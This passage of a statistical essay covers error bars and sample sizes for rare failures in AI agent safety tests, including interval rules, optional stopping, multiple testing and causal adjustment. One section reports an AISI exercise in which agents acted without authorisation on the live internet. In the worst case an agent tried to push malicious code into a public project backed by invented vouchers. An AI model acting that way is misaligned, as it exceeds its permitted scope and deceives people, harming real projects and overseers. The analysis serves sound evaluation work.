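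Some of the artificial scenarios contained an excess of zeros, which is closer to safety testing than an even spread of rates. But the sample sizes still limit what these scenarios can show. With 100 items and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about nine in ten samples contain no failures, so comparing the rules mostly means comparing the intervals they give for zero failures.

No simulation is necessary for a single probability, because the exact coverage follows from the binomial formula. For 250 rollouts it is:

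| Rule | True rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 91.5% | 22.1% | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Wilson | 95.9% | 97.4% | 88.2% | 97.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Jeffreys | 87.8% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Flat prior | 95.9% | 97.4% | 88.2% | 0% |

The Wald interval excludes the true failure probability whenever a sample contains no failures, which happens in 78 per cent of samples when that probability is 0.1 per cent. The coverage shortfall of 2.5 percentage points that Bowyer and colleagues measured at 100 questions is therefore a mild version of the problem.

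The zero in the bottom row arises because the flat-prior interval leaves out 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end. After a sample with no failures, the interval begins at 0.0101 per cent, just above a failure probability of one in ten thousand, and after any failures it begins higher. No study of 250 rollouts can therefore produce a flat-prior interval that contains that value. This can be fixed by having the interval run from 0 to the flat prior's 95 per cent limit of 1.19 per cent when there are no failures.

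### Guaranteed coverage against shorter intervals

Clopper-Pearson is the only one of the five intervals whose coverage never falls below 95 per cent, whatever the true failure probability and the number of rollouts. Bowyer and colleagues call it overly conservative and recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval, because an interval that covers the true value 99 per cent of the time is wider than a 95 per cent interval needs to be.

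For rare failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval is at most slightly wider than the Wilson interval, and most of any extra width is at the lower end. With five failures in 250, the upper ends differ by about 0.01 percentage points and the lower ends by 0.2. With no failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval is the shorter of the two. Someone who mainly wants to know how bad the agent could be can therefore have Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage with almost the same upper end.

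Wilson and Jeffreys intervals both fall short of their nominal coverage at some failure probabilities, but their errors have different consequences. At a true rate of 0.05 per cent, the Wilson interval misses the true rate in 12 per cent of studies. These are the studies that observed a failure, and their intervals lie entirely above the true rate, so they make the agent look worse than it is. For the same reason, coverage falls as low as 84 per cent when the true rate is just below 0.07 per cent, the lower limit of the interval for a single failure.

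When the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the Jeffreys interval misses it in 12 per cent of studies. Two thirds of those misses come from samples with no failures, where the interval ends just below 1 per cent and makes the agent look safer than it is. The miss rate rises and falls as the true rate changes, because the number of failures is a whole number and all studies with the same number get the same interval. When the true rate crosses an endpoint of that interval, those studies all start or stop missing together. The Jeffreys interval does well on average over many true rates, but someone testing one particular agent can't rely on that average.

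A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, most of all when there are no failures. For a sample of 250, the upper end is 46 per cent higher under the flat prior than under the Jeffreys prior when there are no failures, 19 per cent higher when there is one and 6 per cent higher when there are five. The flat prior adds one imaginary failure to the count and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. When there are no real failures, the whole count comes from the prior, so the choice of prior matters much more than it does with five.

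Stronger priors have larger effects. Suppose a developer is confident enough to start as if 1,000 earlier rollouts had been clean. After 250 real rollouts without a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is 0.24 per cent, against 1.19 per cent under the flat prior. Five failures in 250 rollouts would show that the developer's confidence was misplaced, but a clean sample can't, because it fits both the confident prior and the flat one. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the error bars depend on the benchmark results rather than on beliefs about the model. That is a sensible default, although the flat prior also builds in an assumption about rare failures. Before any data, it puts the chance that the failure probability is below 0.1 per cent at only one in a thousand.

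### One end or two

A two-sided interval allows for two errors, a range that is too high and a range that is too low. A release decision usually depends on only one of them. If the rule is "release only if the failure probability is below 2 per cent", a range that is too high can delay a safe agent, but only a range that is too low can lead to the release of an unsafe one. A one-sided upper bound assigns the whole 5 per cent of permitted error to ranges that are too low. This reduces the upper limit from 1.46 to 1.19 per cent for a sample of 250 with no failures, and the Clopper-Pearson limit from 4.61 to 4.16 per cent for five failures.

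A lower bound is appropriate when the goal is to show that a model misbehaves at or above a certain rate, as when a laboratory makes that claim about a competitor's model. If a study describes a rate and readers may need either an upper or a lower bound, it should report a two-sided interval.

The experimenter should choose the type of interval before seeing the data. Suppose a laboratory reports a one-sided bound when it observes no failures and a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval otherwise. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.2 per cent of rollouts, the reported range misses that rate in about 6 per cent of studies instead of at most 5 per cent.

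A one-sided bound should also come from the exact rule. A one-sided 95 per cent Wilson bound uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and gives an upper limit of 1.07 per cent when 250 rollouts contain no failures. An agent with a failure probability just above that limit has a 6.8 per cent chance of completing 250 rollouts without a failure, which is more than the 5 per cent the bound should allow.

### Ten runs out of 122

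In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer refused the code.

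The report lists 19 such actions, but one run can contain several, so 19/122 would not be a proportion. The estimate is the share of runs that contain at least one violation, which is 10/122, or 8.2 per cent. Wald gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 13.1 per cent, Wilson and the flat prior both give 4.5 to 14.4, Jeffreys gives 4.3 to 14.1, and Clopper-Pearson gives 4.0 to 14.6. With ten events, the choice of rule barely matters, and even Wald is only about a percentage point too low at each end.

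The set of runs the interval describes matters much more. The exercise involved seven models on two simulated networks, and the violations were very unevenly spread. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. According to AISI, the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports the same count from Anthropic's own investigation.

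| Runs | With violations | Share | 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |

The pooled rate of 8.2 per cent applies to a mix of runs in which 35 per cent use Mythos 5. If each of the seven models had made up an equal share of the runs and kept its observed rate, the pooled rate would be 3.4 per cent, which is below all the pooled intervals except Wald's. The other five models had no failures, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and even nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 28 per cent.

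The testing conditions limit the claim further. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left, so the binomial intervals are probably too narrow even for these conditions.

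The failure rate can depend heavily on the starting point. In a follow-up, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from a particular point in its transcript. The model began the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). This is consistent with the 21 per cent figure because 83 per cent is the probability of an attack for an agent that has already reached that point, whereas 21 per cent is the share of Mythos 5 runs, counted from the start, that contained any violation.

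### Stopping when the result looks good

All the coverage figures above assume the experimenter fixed the number of rollouts in advance. In practice, people often check the results as they arrive and stop when they like them.

Suppose a laboratory may release an agent once the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is below 1 per cent. 299 rollouts with no failures are enough. If there is a failure, the laboratory can keep testing, because 473 rollouts with one failure would also be enough, as would 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. An agent that fails in exactly 1 per cent of rollouts has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing any single one of these tests. But a laboratory that continues until the agent passes one test or has failed all five will release that agent about 12 per cent of the time. With no limit on the number of rollouts, it would be certain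 to release the agent eventually.

Stopping at the first failure instead biases the estimate upward. If an experimenter runs an agent until it fails and reports 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the average estimate for a true failure probability of 0.1 per cent is 0.69 per cent, almost seven times the true value. AISI's exercise did not stop at the first failure, since the violations began on 25 July and the team noticed them on 28 July. But the team then terminated all the runs because of what it had found, so the sample size depended partly on the behaviour it was measuring.

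Some Bayesians see no problem here, because the plausibility curve after k failures in n rollouts is the same whatever made the experimenter stop. Someone who really holds the prior can still believe the interval. But its coverage still falls, and a regulator who must rely on reports from many laboratories has good reason to care how often those reports are wrong.

Confidence sequences are designed to remain valid whenever the experimenter stops, for whatever reason. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every rollout, and in at least 95 per cent of studies, all of these intervals contain the true value.

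One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against a proposed failure probability p, at odds that would be fair if p were true. If the gambler spreads the bets according to the flat prior, the fortune after k failures in n rollouts is

(average of q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) over all q from 0 to 1) / (p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)).

If p is the true value, the gambler can expect neither to gain nor to lose. A theorem by the French mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 pounds to one in 20. The 95 per cent sequence discards every p against which the gambler has reached 20 pounds. For a clean sample, the average in the numerator is 1/(n + 1), so the upper end is

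1 − (20(n + 1))^(−1/n).

After 250 clean rollouts, this upper limit is 3.4 per cent, nearly three times the fixed-sample bound of 1.19 per cent. After 1,000, it is 0.99 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent for the fixed-sample bound. Concentrating the bets on low failure probabilities gives tighter limits for clean samples but wider ones if the agent fails often.

A laboratory can check the results after every rollout and still use the ordinary bound for samples with no failures if it commits in advance to end the test at the first failure and count the agent as not having passed. That bound drops below the true failure probability p only after about 3/p rollouts without a failure, and the chance of getting that far is at most 5 per cent however often the laboratory checks.

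### Testing twenty behaviours at once

Safety evaluations rarely look for just one kind of misconduct. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent for twenty, such as deleting files or hiding errors, with a separate set of 250 rollouts for each. Every 95 per cent bound may be wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty is wrong can be as high as

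1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of behaviours, so each bound gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and has to hold at the 99.75 per cent level. For a behaviour that never occurred in its 250 rollouts, the upper bound rises from 1.19 per cent to

1 − 0.0025^(1/250) = 2.37 per cent.

To bring the bound back to 1.19 per cent, the laboratory needs 500 rollouts per behaviour, or 10,000 in total instead of 5,000. The correction is valid however the twenty results depend on each other. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo adopts for sets of intervals, uses 1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.00256 per behaviour. It is exact when the results are independent, but here it gives almost the same bound, 2.36 per cent.

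Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If each of the twenty behaviours occurs in 1 per cent of rollouts, the chance that at least one of them will be absent from its 250 rollouts is 82 per cent. A laboratory that publishes only that result will appear to have an impressive clean sample, though it was likely to get one by chance.

No correction is needed if the laboratory checks the same 250 rollouts for all twenty behaviours and finds none of them. The usual bound of 1.19 per cent then applies to the chance that a rollout shows any of the twenty, and therefore to the chance that it shows each one.

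## How does sampling error pass into a computed interventional probability?

The intervals compared so far are for a single probability that the experimenter estimates directly from a count. The adjustment formula instead computes an interventional probability by averaging cell probabilities, weighted by the probability of each value of the background feature. Sampling error in every cell probability and every weight affects the result, so an interval based only on the total number of rollouts can be far too narrow.

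### Adding up the errors

For each background value, let w be its weight, p the true probability in its cell and n the number of rollouts in that cell. Let N be the number of rollouts from which the experimenter estimates the weights. The true answer is θ = Σ w × p, and the computed answer differs from it by roughly

Σ w × (error in p) + Σ p × (error in w).

This leaves out the products of two errors, which are small unless a cell is nearly empty. The cells contain different rollouts, so their errors are independent and the variances add. Each estimated p has variance p(1 − p)/n, and multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w². The errors in the weights depend on how much the cell probabilities differ from one another, since misjudging the mix of floors does no harm if the agent behaves the same on all of them. The result is

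variance ≈ Σ w² × p(1 − p)/n + (Σ w × p² − θ²)/N.

The invented cell values for agent A in the maze were 0.996 on the left floor and 0.076 on the right, each weighted one half. With 250 rollouts in each of the two cells, and weights estimated from all 1,000, the left floor contributes 0.000004 to the variance, the right floor 0.000070 and the weights 0.000212. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of 0.017, so the published 0.536 would have a margin of error of about ±0.033.

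Three quarters of that variance comes from the weights, and the experimenter can avoid it by choosing each rollout's floor with a fair coin. The weights are then known to be one half, and the standard error falls to 0.009. Counting left turns in the same 500 rollouts with a pill on the left would give a standard error of 0.022, because the number of rollouts with each floor would also vary by chance. A calculation can therefore be more precise than a direct count when every cell contains many rollouts.

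Errors in the weights may be visible in the published maze results. Agent B ignores the floor and follows the pill, which lies on the left half the time, so it should go left with probability 0.5 when the experimenter sets the floor to grass. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* reports 0.515. The share of left pills in 1,000 mazes has a standard error of 0.016, so a small surplus of left pills would explain the difference. Agent A's 0.536 is harder to explain this way, because 53.6 per cent of the floors would have to be left floors. If left and right were equally likely, a share that far from one half would occur in only about one in forty studies of 1,000 mazes.

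### One thin cell

The arithmetic changes when one combination is rare. Suppose the pill lies on the left in only 1 per cent of mazes with a right floor and in 99 per cent of mazes with a left floor. Of 1,000 mazes, about 500 have a right floor, and five of those have a left pill. The thin cell's contribution to the variance is now

0.5² × 0.076 × 0.924 / 5 = 0.0035,

which is 94 per cent of the total, and the standard error rises from 0.017 to 0.061. A million further mazes in which floor and pill match would reduce it only to 0.059, since none of them would add a rollout to the thin cell.

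A cell can have a large weight and few rollouts because the two depend on different things. The weight is how common the background value is overall, while the number of rollouts also depends on how often the feature under study takes the required value against that background. Call this second probability π. A cell then receives about N × w × π rollouts, and substituting this for n turns its contribution to the variance into

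w × p(1 − p) / (N × π).

Only 1% of right-floor mazes have a left pill (π = 0.01), so the thin cell contributes a hundred times as much as it would if they all did.

Positivity requires π to be greater than zero for every background value that occurs. If π is zero somewhere, the formula needs a cell that no undisturbed rollout can fill. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, distinguishes two kinds of violation. A deterministic violation occurs when a combination of background value and treatment is impossible, as with a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. A stochastic violation occurs when the combination is possible but happens to be rare or absent in the data. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) gives the example of a small study in which no male diabetic happened to receive the treatment.

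An empty cell looks the same whether the violation is deterministic or stochastic. *Positivity* (2022) illustrates this with a sample whose empty cells are a deterministic violation for one target population and a stochastic one for another. Someone who can only watch agent A in its natural mazes faces a deterministic violation, because a left pill never appears on a right floor in those mazes. For an experimenter who can edit the maze, the missing combination is only a gap in the data. In the hysterectomy example, a medical researcher can't remove the obstacle, and the effect itself is undefined.

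Positivity in this strict sense is also too weak to be much use in practice. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) notes that the standard algorithms for deciding whether observations determine a causal effect assume that every combination of the observed variables has a probability above zero. A combination with a probability of one in a billion meets that assumption, but no experimenter could wait long enough to collect adequate data on it. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) therefore treats practical violations as a property of the data set and tests for them separately for each causal question. The question matters because a combination with few observations harms the estimate only if the calculation gives it weight. Similarly, *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics* notes that a near violation,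 where the probability is positive but close to zero, inflates the variance more for one definition of a treatment's direct effect than for another.

### The agent that nearly always took the key

The key-and-door test in Déletang and colleagues' study probably contains a cell with a single rollout. An agent starts in a room with a key and a door, with a reward behind the door. The door is open or closed at random, and the agent needs the key only if it is closed. In this test, agent A leaves the key behind in about half of the rollouts with an open door. Agent B, which trained only with closed doors, takes the key almost every time.

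| How often the agent gets the reward when... | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| it happens to take the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| it happens to leave the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| the experimenter makes it take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| the experimenter makes it go without the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |

Agent A's result is 0.497 because, without a key, it succeeds whenever the door is open, which is half the time. Agent B should get about the same result, unless missing the key somehow stops it from walking through an open door.

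Déletang and colleagues do not publish the counts for this test, but those inferred earlier from how often agent B takes the key (500 rollouts for each state of the door, with a single miss when it was open) also fit both of its low figures. Suppose agent B got the reward in that one rollout anyway. The flat prior then puts its chance of success with an open door and no key at

(1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

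The cell for a closed door and no key would have had no natural rollouts at all. The flat prior alone would give 1/2 for it, and agent B's interventional probability would then be 0.583 instead of 0.334. The published figure requires a value near 0.002, which is what about 500 forced rollouts without a success would produce (1/502). The two probabilities are then

P(reward | do(no key)) = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.002 = 0.334

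P(reward | no key) = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.002 = 0.445.

The weights in the second line reflect how often agent B leaves the key under each condition. With the flat prior, the estimates are 2/502 for open doors and 1/502 for closed ones. Closed doors therefore get a third of the weight, all of it from an imaginary rollout that the prior adds, since the only real rollout without a key had an open door.

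This reconstruction is the simplest fit, not a record of what happened. If five of the rollouts with a key also failed, four with the door closed and one with it open, the reconstruction reproduces ten of the eleven probabilities listed for agent B to three decimals. It gives a path effect (the amount by which closing the door changes the chance of a reward through the agent's decision to take the key) of 0.0013, slightly below the 0.0014 reported in the study, so the actual counts or weights may have differed a little.

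The study's procedure could explain why one cell got so little attention. Déletang and colleagues sampled new rollouts when an intervention created a situation that the system would never enter by itself. They didn't do this for situations already in the data, because samples for them existed. Under that rule, a single rollout without a key behind an open door would be enough for the cell to get no new rollouts.

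Agent B had one success in one attempt. The exact 95 per cent interval for that success rate runs from 0.025 to 1, so agent B's interventional probability without the key could lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.50. Agent A had around 240 rollouts in the same cell. If the share of open doors is known to be one half, the standard error of agent A's estimate of 0.497 is about 0.003, compared with 0.12 for agent B, although both estimates would be based on 1,000 rollouts.

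The likely error here makes agent B look worse than it is. If agent B can walk through an open door without a key, as it did in the only rollout that tested this, its true figure is close to 0.50, and the flat prior has overstated its failures. The prior would also have overstated the effect of the key, which is computed as 0.993 − 0.334 = 0.66 for agent B, compared with 0.48 for agent A. A reader could conclude that the key matters more to agent B, when the difference may come entirely from the one imaginary failure that the prior adds. The key could really matter more to agent B, since it never trained with open doors, but one rollout can't establish that.

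Raw frequencies tend to err the other way. With one success in one rollout, the fraction is 1, and the computed interventional probability is 0.50. That is probably about right for agent B, but only by luck. An agent that failed in a fifth of such rollouts would still succeed in a single attempt 80 per cent of the time, and the raw calculation would then show no failures in that cell. Like the Wald interval, it would also show no uncertainty there, even though that cell has the least data.

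The same thin cell barely affects other conclusions of the study, such as that the state of the door guides agent A's decision about the key but not agent B's. Agent B's path effect is the key's effect multiplied by the difference in how often the agent takes the key with the door closed and open. That difference is only about 0.002. Allowing for the uncertainty in all of these numbers, agent B's path effect lies between about −0.003 and 0.007, compared with 0.234 for agent A.

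### Putting rollouts where the calculation needs them

The best remedy is to force the missing combination. In the reconstruction, agent B went without the key behind an open door once in 1,000 rollouts. At that rate, observing 100 such cases by chance would take about 100,000 rollouts, but an experimenter who can start the system in that situation needs only 100. If 250 forced rollouts all succeeded, the range for agent B's interventional probability would shrink from 0.01–0.50 to 0.49–0.50.

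The experimenter still has to decide what "without the key" means. Removing the key from the room changes what the agent sees, while leaving a key that the agent can see but not pick up might keep it busy until time runs out. These interventions could have different success rates, so the forced rollouts should use the one that the causal claim describes.

Once the experimenter can fill any cell, the variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. With known weights, the variance is smallest when each cell receives rollouts in proportion to

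w × √(p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For agent A's two cells in the maze, it would put 96 of 500 rollouts on the left floor and 404 on the right, where the agent is less predictable. This lowers the standard error modestly, from 0.0086 with an even split to 0.0073. But the rule is risky when failures are rare. If a pilot sample shows no failures in a cell, the estimated p(1 − p) is zero and the rule assigns that cell no more rollouts, even though it may contain the failure mode the experimenter is looking for. Setting a minimum number of rollouts for every cell prevents this. The rule of three is a sensible way to choose the minimum, since 300 rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure probability in that cell.

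Theoretical results also show the advantage of forcing. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) shows how many interventions and samples are enough to test whether a system matches a hypothesised causal model under every possible intervention. If the system has V variables and its causal connections are suitably limited, the number of interventions needs to grow only in proportion to log V. Each intervention needs roughly V/ε² samples, where ε is the largest discrepancy the experimenter is willing to overlook. The bound does not depend on how rare any combination is, because the experimenter does not have to wait for rare combinations to occur.

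### An interval for the final answer

If some cells must have few samples, the experimenter can at least report how uncertain the final answer is. The flat prior gives each cell a plausibility curve as well as an average. A program draws one value at random from each cell's curve, draws the weights from their own curve if they are unknown, and puts all the values into the adjustment formula. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the answers form a credible interval for the interventional probability.

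For agent B without the key, this gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.49. It is narrower than the range of 0.01 to 0.50 above because, under the flat prior, very low success rates are implausible after one success. Both are wide enough to show how little the study measured. Draws from an empty cell spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the method also reveals empty cells, which the flat prior's estimate of 1/2 hides.

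A faster method needs no random draws. *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper, 2013) shows how uncertainty in the probability tables of a network of variables affects any conditional probability computed from them. The method combines the probability's sensitivity to each table entry with that entry's variance, much as the formula at the start of this section does for weights and cells. This takes about as long as computing the probability itself. In the paper's experiments, the intervals were fairly accurate across a wide range of networks and close to those from random draws.

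However, the proof that the method works assumes that the amount of data behind every row of the tables grows without limit. In one set of experiments, Van Allen and colleagues also drew the true tables from the flat prior, which rarely produces probabilities near 0 or 1. Agent B's case matches neither the assumption nor those experiments. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.57, but the probability can't be as high as 0.57 because the agent can't pass a closed door without a key. When a cell has little data, random draws are safer, and they take seconds on an ordinary computer.

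### What the sample-size theorems guarantee

The variance formula is an approximation for one system. Theorists have also asked how many undisturbed observations guarantee an accurate interventional probability for any system of a given kind. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations*, gave what they believed to be the first such bound that does not assume a particular mathematical form for the relationships between variables. It covers interventions on a single variable when the analyst knows the causal graph and the graph permits the calculation. The required number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors and a constant,

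s^(2kd) × V / (α^k × ε²).

V is the number of observed variables, s is the number of values each can take, d is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has, and k is the size of the largest group of variables linked through hidden common causes. With that many samples, an algorithm can, with high probability, estimate the interventional distribution to within a total variation distance of ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so the estimated probability of every event is then within ε of its true value.

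The theorem replaces plain positivity with a stronger condition, α-strong positivity. It applies to the variable under study, the variables linked to it through hidden common causes, and the direct causes of all of these. Every combination of their values must have a probability greater than α. In the maze, these variables are the pill and the floor. Two of their four combinations never occur in Agent A's natural mazes, so no positive α satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee for those mazes. When all four are equally common, α can be just under 0.25. The algorithm estimates its tables with the same flat-prior formula as the DeepMind study, but it requires enough samples in each relevant cell that the imaginary rollouts have little effect.

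The guarantee is much too cautious for choosing how many rollouts to run. For the randomised maze and an ε of 0.05, the expression above comes to about five million, ignoring the constant and the logarithms, while the variance formula gives a margin of ±0.033 from 1,000 rollouts. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that some dependence on α is unavoidable, using an example much like agent A's maze. Two variables, which could be the floor and the pill, disagree with probability α. Two possible agents behave identically when the variables agree and slightly differently when they disagree. Telling the agents apart to within ε takes on the order of 1/(α × ε²) samples, because only samples in which the variables disagree help to distinguish them.

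A follow-up, *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021), extends the guarantee to interventions on several variables at once, but the exponent on α in the bound then grows with the number of variables. If an intervention sets three variables, none of which shares a hidden cause with another variable, an α of 0.01 can raise the bound by a factor of a million.

For the adjustment formula itself, Choo, Squires and colleagues found a tighter bound in *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024). With C combinations of background values, the number of samples is at most about

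C/(ε × π) + 1/(ε² × π) + C/ε²,

again up to constants and logarithms, where π is now the smallest such probability across all backgrounds. For the randomised maze and an ε of 0.05 this is about 1,700, much closer to what the variance formula suggests. The trouble is C, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no background feature.

Ten such features give 1,024 backgrounds and, with two values of the feature under study, 2,048 cells. If each of 1,000 rollouts is equally likely to fall in any cell, about 61 per cent of the cells stay empty. Suppose the agent's true failure probability is 1 per cent in every cell. If the backgrounds have known, equal weights, the estimated interventional failure probability under the flat prior would average 43 per cent, nearly all of it from imaginary failures. Raw frequencies would avoid that error, but an analyst who skipped the empty cells would learn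 nothing about failures confined to them.

Choo and colleagues propose adjusting for fewer features. If one background feature already blocks every path through which a common cause could bias the estimate, adding ten more leaves less data in each cell without removing any bias. Their algorithms search for a smaller set and can accept one that is slightly wrong when the bias it introduces is smaller than the sampling error it removes. This tradeoff is reasonable for average behaviour but needs more care for rare failures, because a feature that hardly affects the average may determine whether a particular failure can happen.

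None of these bounds helps an analyst who knows only that the smallest probability is above zero. In *PAC-Causal Learnability* (2025), Wei, Jha and Page distinguish identifiable effects, which unlimited data would determine, from learnable ones, for which some finite sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every system under consideration. They give an example that is identifiable in each case but not learnable, because the source of useful variation can be arbitrarily weak. Similarly, if floor and pill disagree in the maze with some unknown probability above zero, enough rollouts will show what the agent follows, but no number chosen in advance is certain to be enough.

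Even where the guarantees hold, they limit only the absolute error, which makes them weak for rare failures. If an agent's failure probability p under some intervention is one in 10,000, a guarantee with an ε of 0.01 allows any estimate from 0 to 1.01 per cent. An algorithm that always returned zero, whatever the data, would satisfy it. Estimating p to within a tenth of its value would require an ε of 0.00001, and the factor 1/ε² alone would then be ten billion. Counting failures directly under the intervention needs about 100/p rollouts, or one million, for the same relative accuracy. Direct counting needs fewer because the variance p(1 − p) is small for rare failures, whereas the theorems must also cover events with a probability near one half, where the variance is largest.

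## How many rollouts show that an intervention changes behaviour, or does not?

A causal claim about behaviour compares two failure probabilities, with and without the intervention, and the estimate of each contains sampling error. The risk difference subtracts one probability from the other, and the risk ratio divides one by the other. If renaming a tool raises an agent's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the risk difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but the risk ratio is 5.

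A rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 50.4 per cent are both differences of 0.4 percentage points, but the first multiplies the rate by 5 and the second by 1.008. Either rise means 4,000 extra failures in a million uses, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent. Someone looking for the cause of the failures will care more about the ratio, because a feature that makes a failure five times as common clearly has something to do with it, however rare the failure is.

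### Five failures against none

Suppose an agent never fails in 250 rollouts without the intervention and fails five times in 250 with it. The estimated difference is 2 percentage points. The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed an interval for such differences that combines the Wilson intervals of the two conditions. With observed fractions p̂₁ and p̂₂, and Wilson limits l and u for each, it runs from

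(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

to

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²).

The Wilson interval is 0.86 to 4.60 per cent for five failures and 0 to 1.51 per cent for none. The interval for the difference in failure rates therefore runs from 2.0 − √(1.14² + 1.51²), or 0.10, to 4.60 percentage points.

Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, starts from the assumption that the intervention has no effect. The five failures would then have happened anyway, and only chance decided which of the 500 rollouts they fell in. The probability that all five fell in the 250 rollouts with the intervention is

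(250 × 249 × 248 × 247 × 246) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) = 0.031.

A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, five failures without the intervention and none with it, which doubles the probability to 0.061. This p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the intervention makes no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

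| Failures without and with the intervention (250 rollouts each) | Difference in points | 95% Newcombe interval | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.51 to 1.51 | 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 2.0 | 0.10 to 4.60 | 0.061 |
| 1 and 6 | 2.0 | −0.24 to 4.76 | 0.12 |
| 0 and 6 | 2.4 | 0.41 to 5.14 | 0.030 |

Five failures in one condition and none in the other would not be significant even with larger samples. If the intervention has no effect, each failure is about equally likely to occur in either condition, so the p-value is close to 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 whether each condition has 250 rollouts or 250,000. An experiment of this size or larger, with equal numbers of rollouts in both conditions, needs at least six failures in total before Fisher's test can give a p-value below 0.05.

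For five failures against none, Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but Fisher's test is not significant. Fisher's test is strict because it guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, and with so few failures the actual rate is much lower. If each condition has 250 rollouts and a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the test gives a false alarm in fewer than one study in a hundred. Newcombe's interval is an approximation without that guarantee. The experimenter should choose between the two methods before seeing the data, as with one-sided and two-sided intervals.

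Arawjo warns that checking whether two conditions' separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, does not show whether the conditions differ. In the row with six failures, the Wilson intervals of 0 to 1.51 per cent and 1.10 to 5.14 per cent overlap, yet both methods in the table find a difference. The overlap check is too strict because it treats the two rates as possibly equal even when that would require both estimates to be badly wrong in opposite directions at once.

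A few failures can show that an intervention makes failure more likely, but not by what factor. When the condition without the intervention has no failures, the estimated risk ratio is infinite. An exact 95 per cent interval, calculated from how the failures divide between the conditions, starts at about 0.92 for five failures with the intervention and none without, and at about 1.18 for six with and none without. Neither interval has an upper limit. For five failures with the intervention and one without, the interval runs from 0.56 to 236.

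### Planning for a given effect

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a stated size. The sample size for a given power follows from the standard error of the difference. With n rollouts in each condition, that standard error is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports an effect when the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference d, and 80 per cent of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. To detect the effect in 80 per cent of studies, d must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

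n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

For failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, this is 7.85 × 0.005974 / 0.000016, or about 2,900 rollouts per condition. On average, that many rollouts would produce about three failures at the lower rate and fifteen at the higher.

| Failure probabilities | Difference in points | Ratio | Rollouts per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
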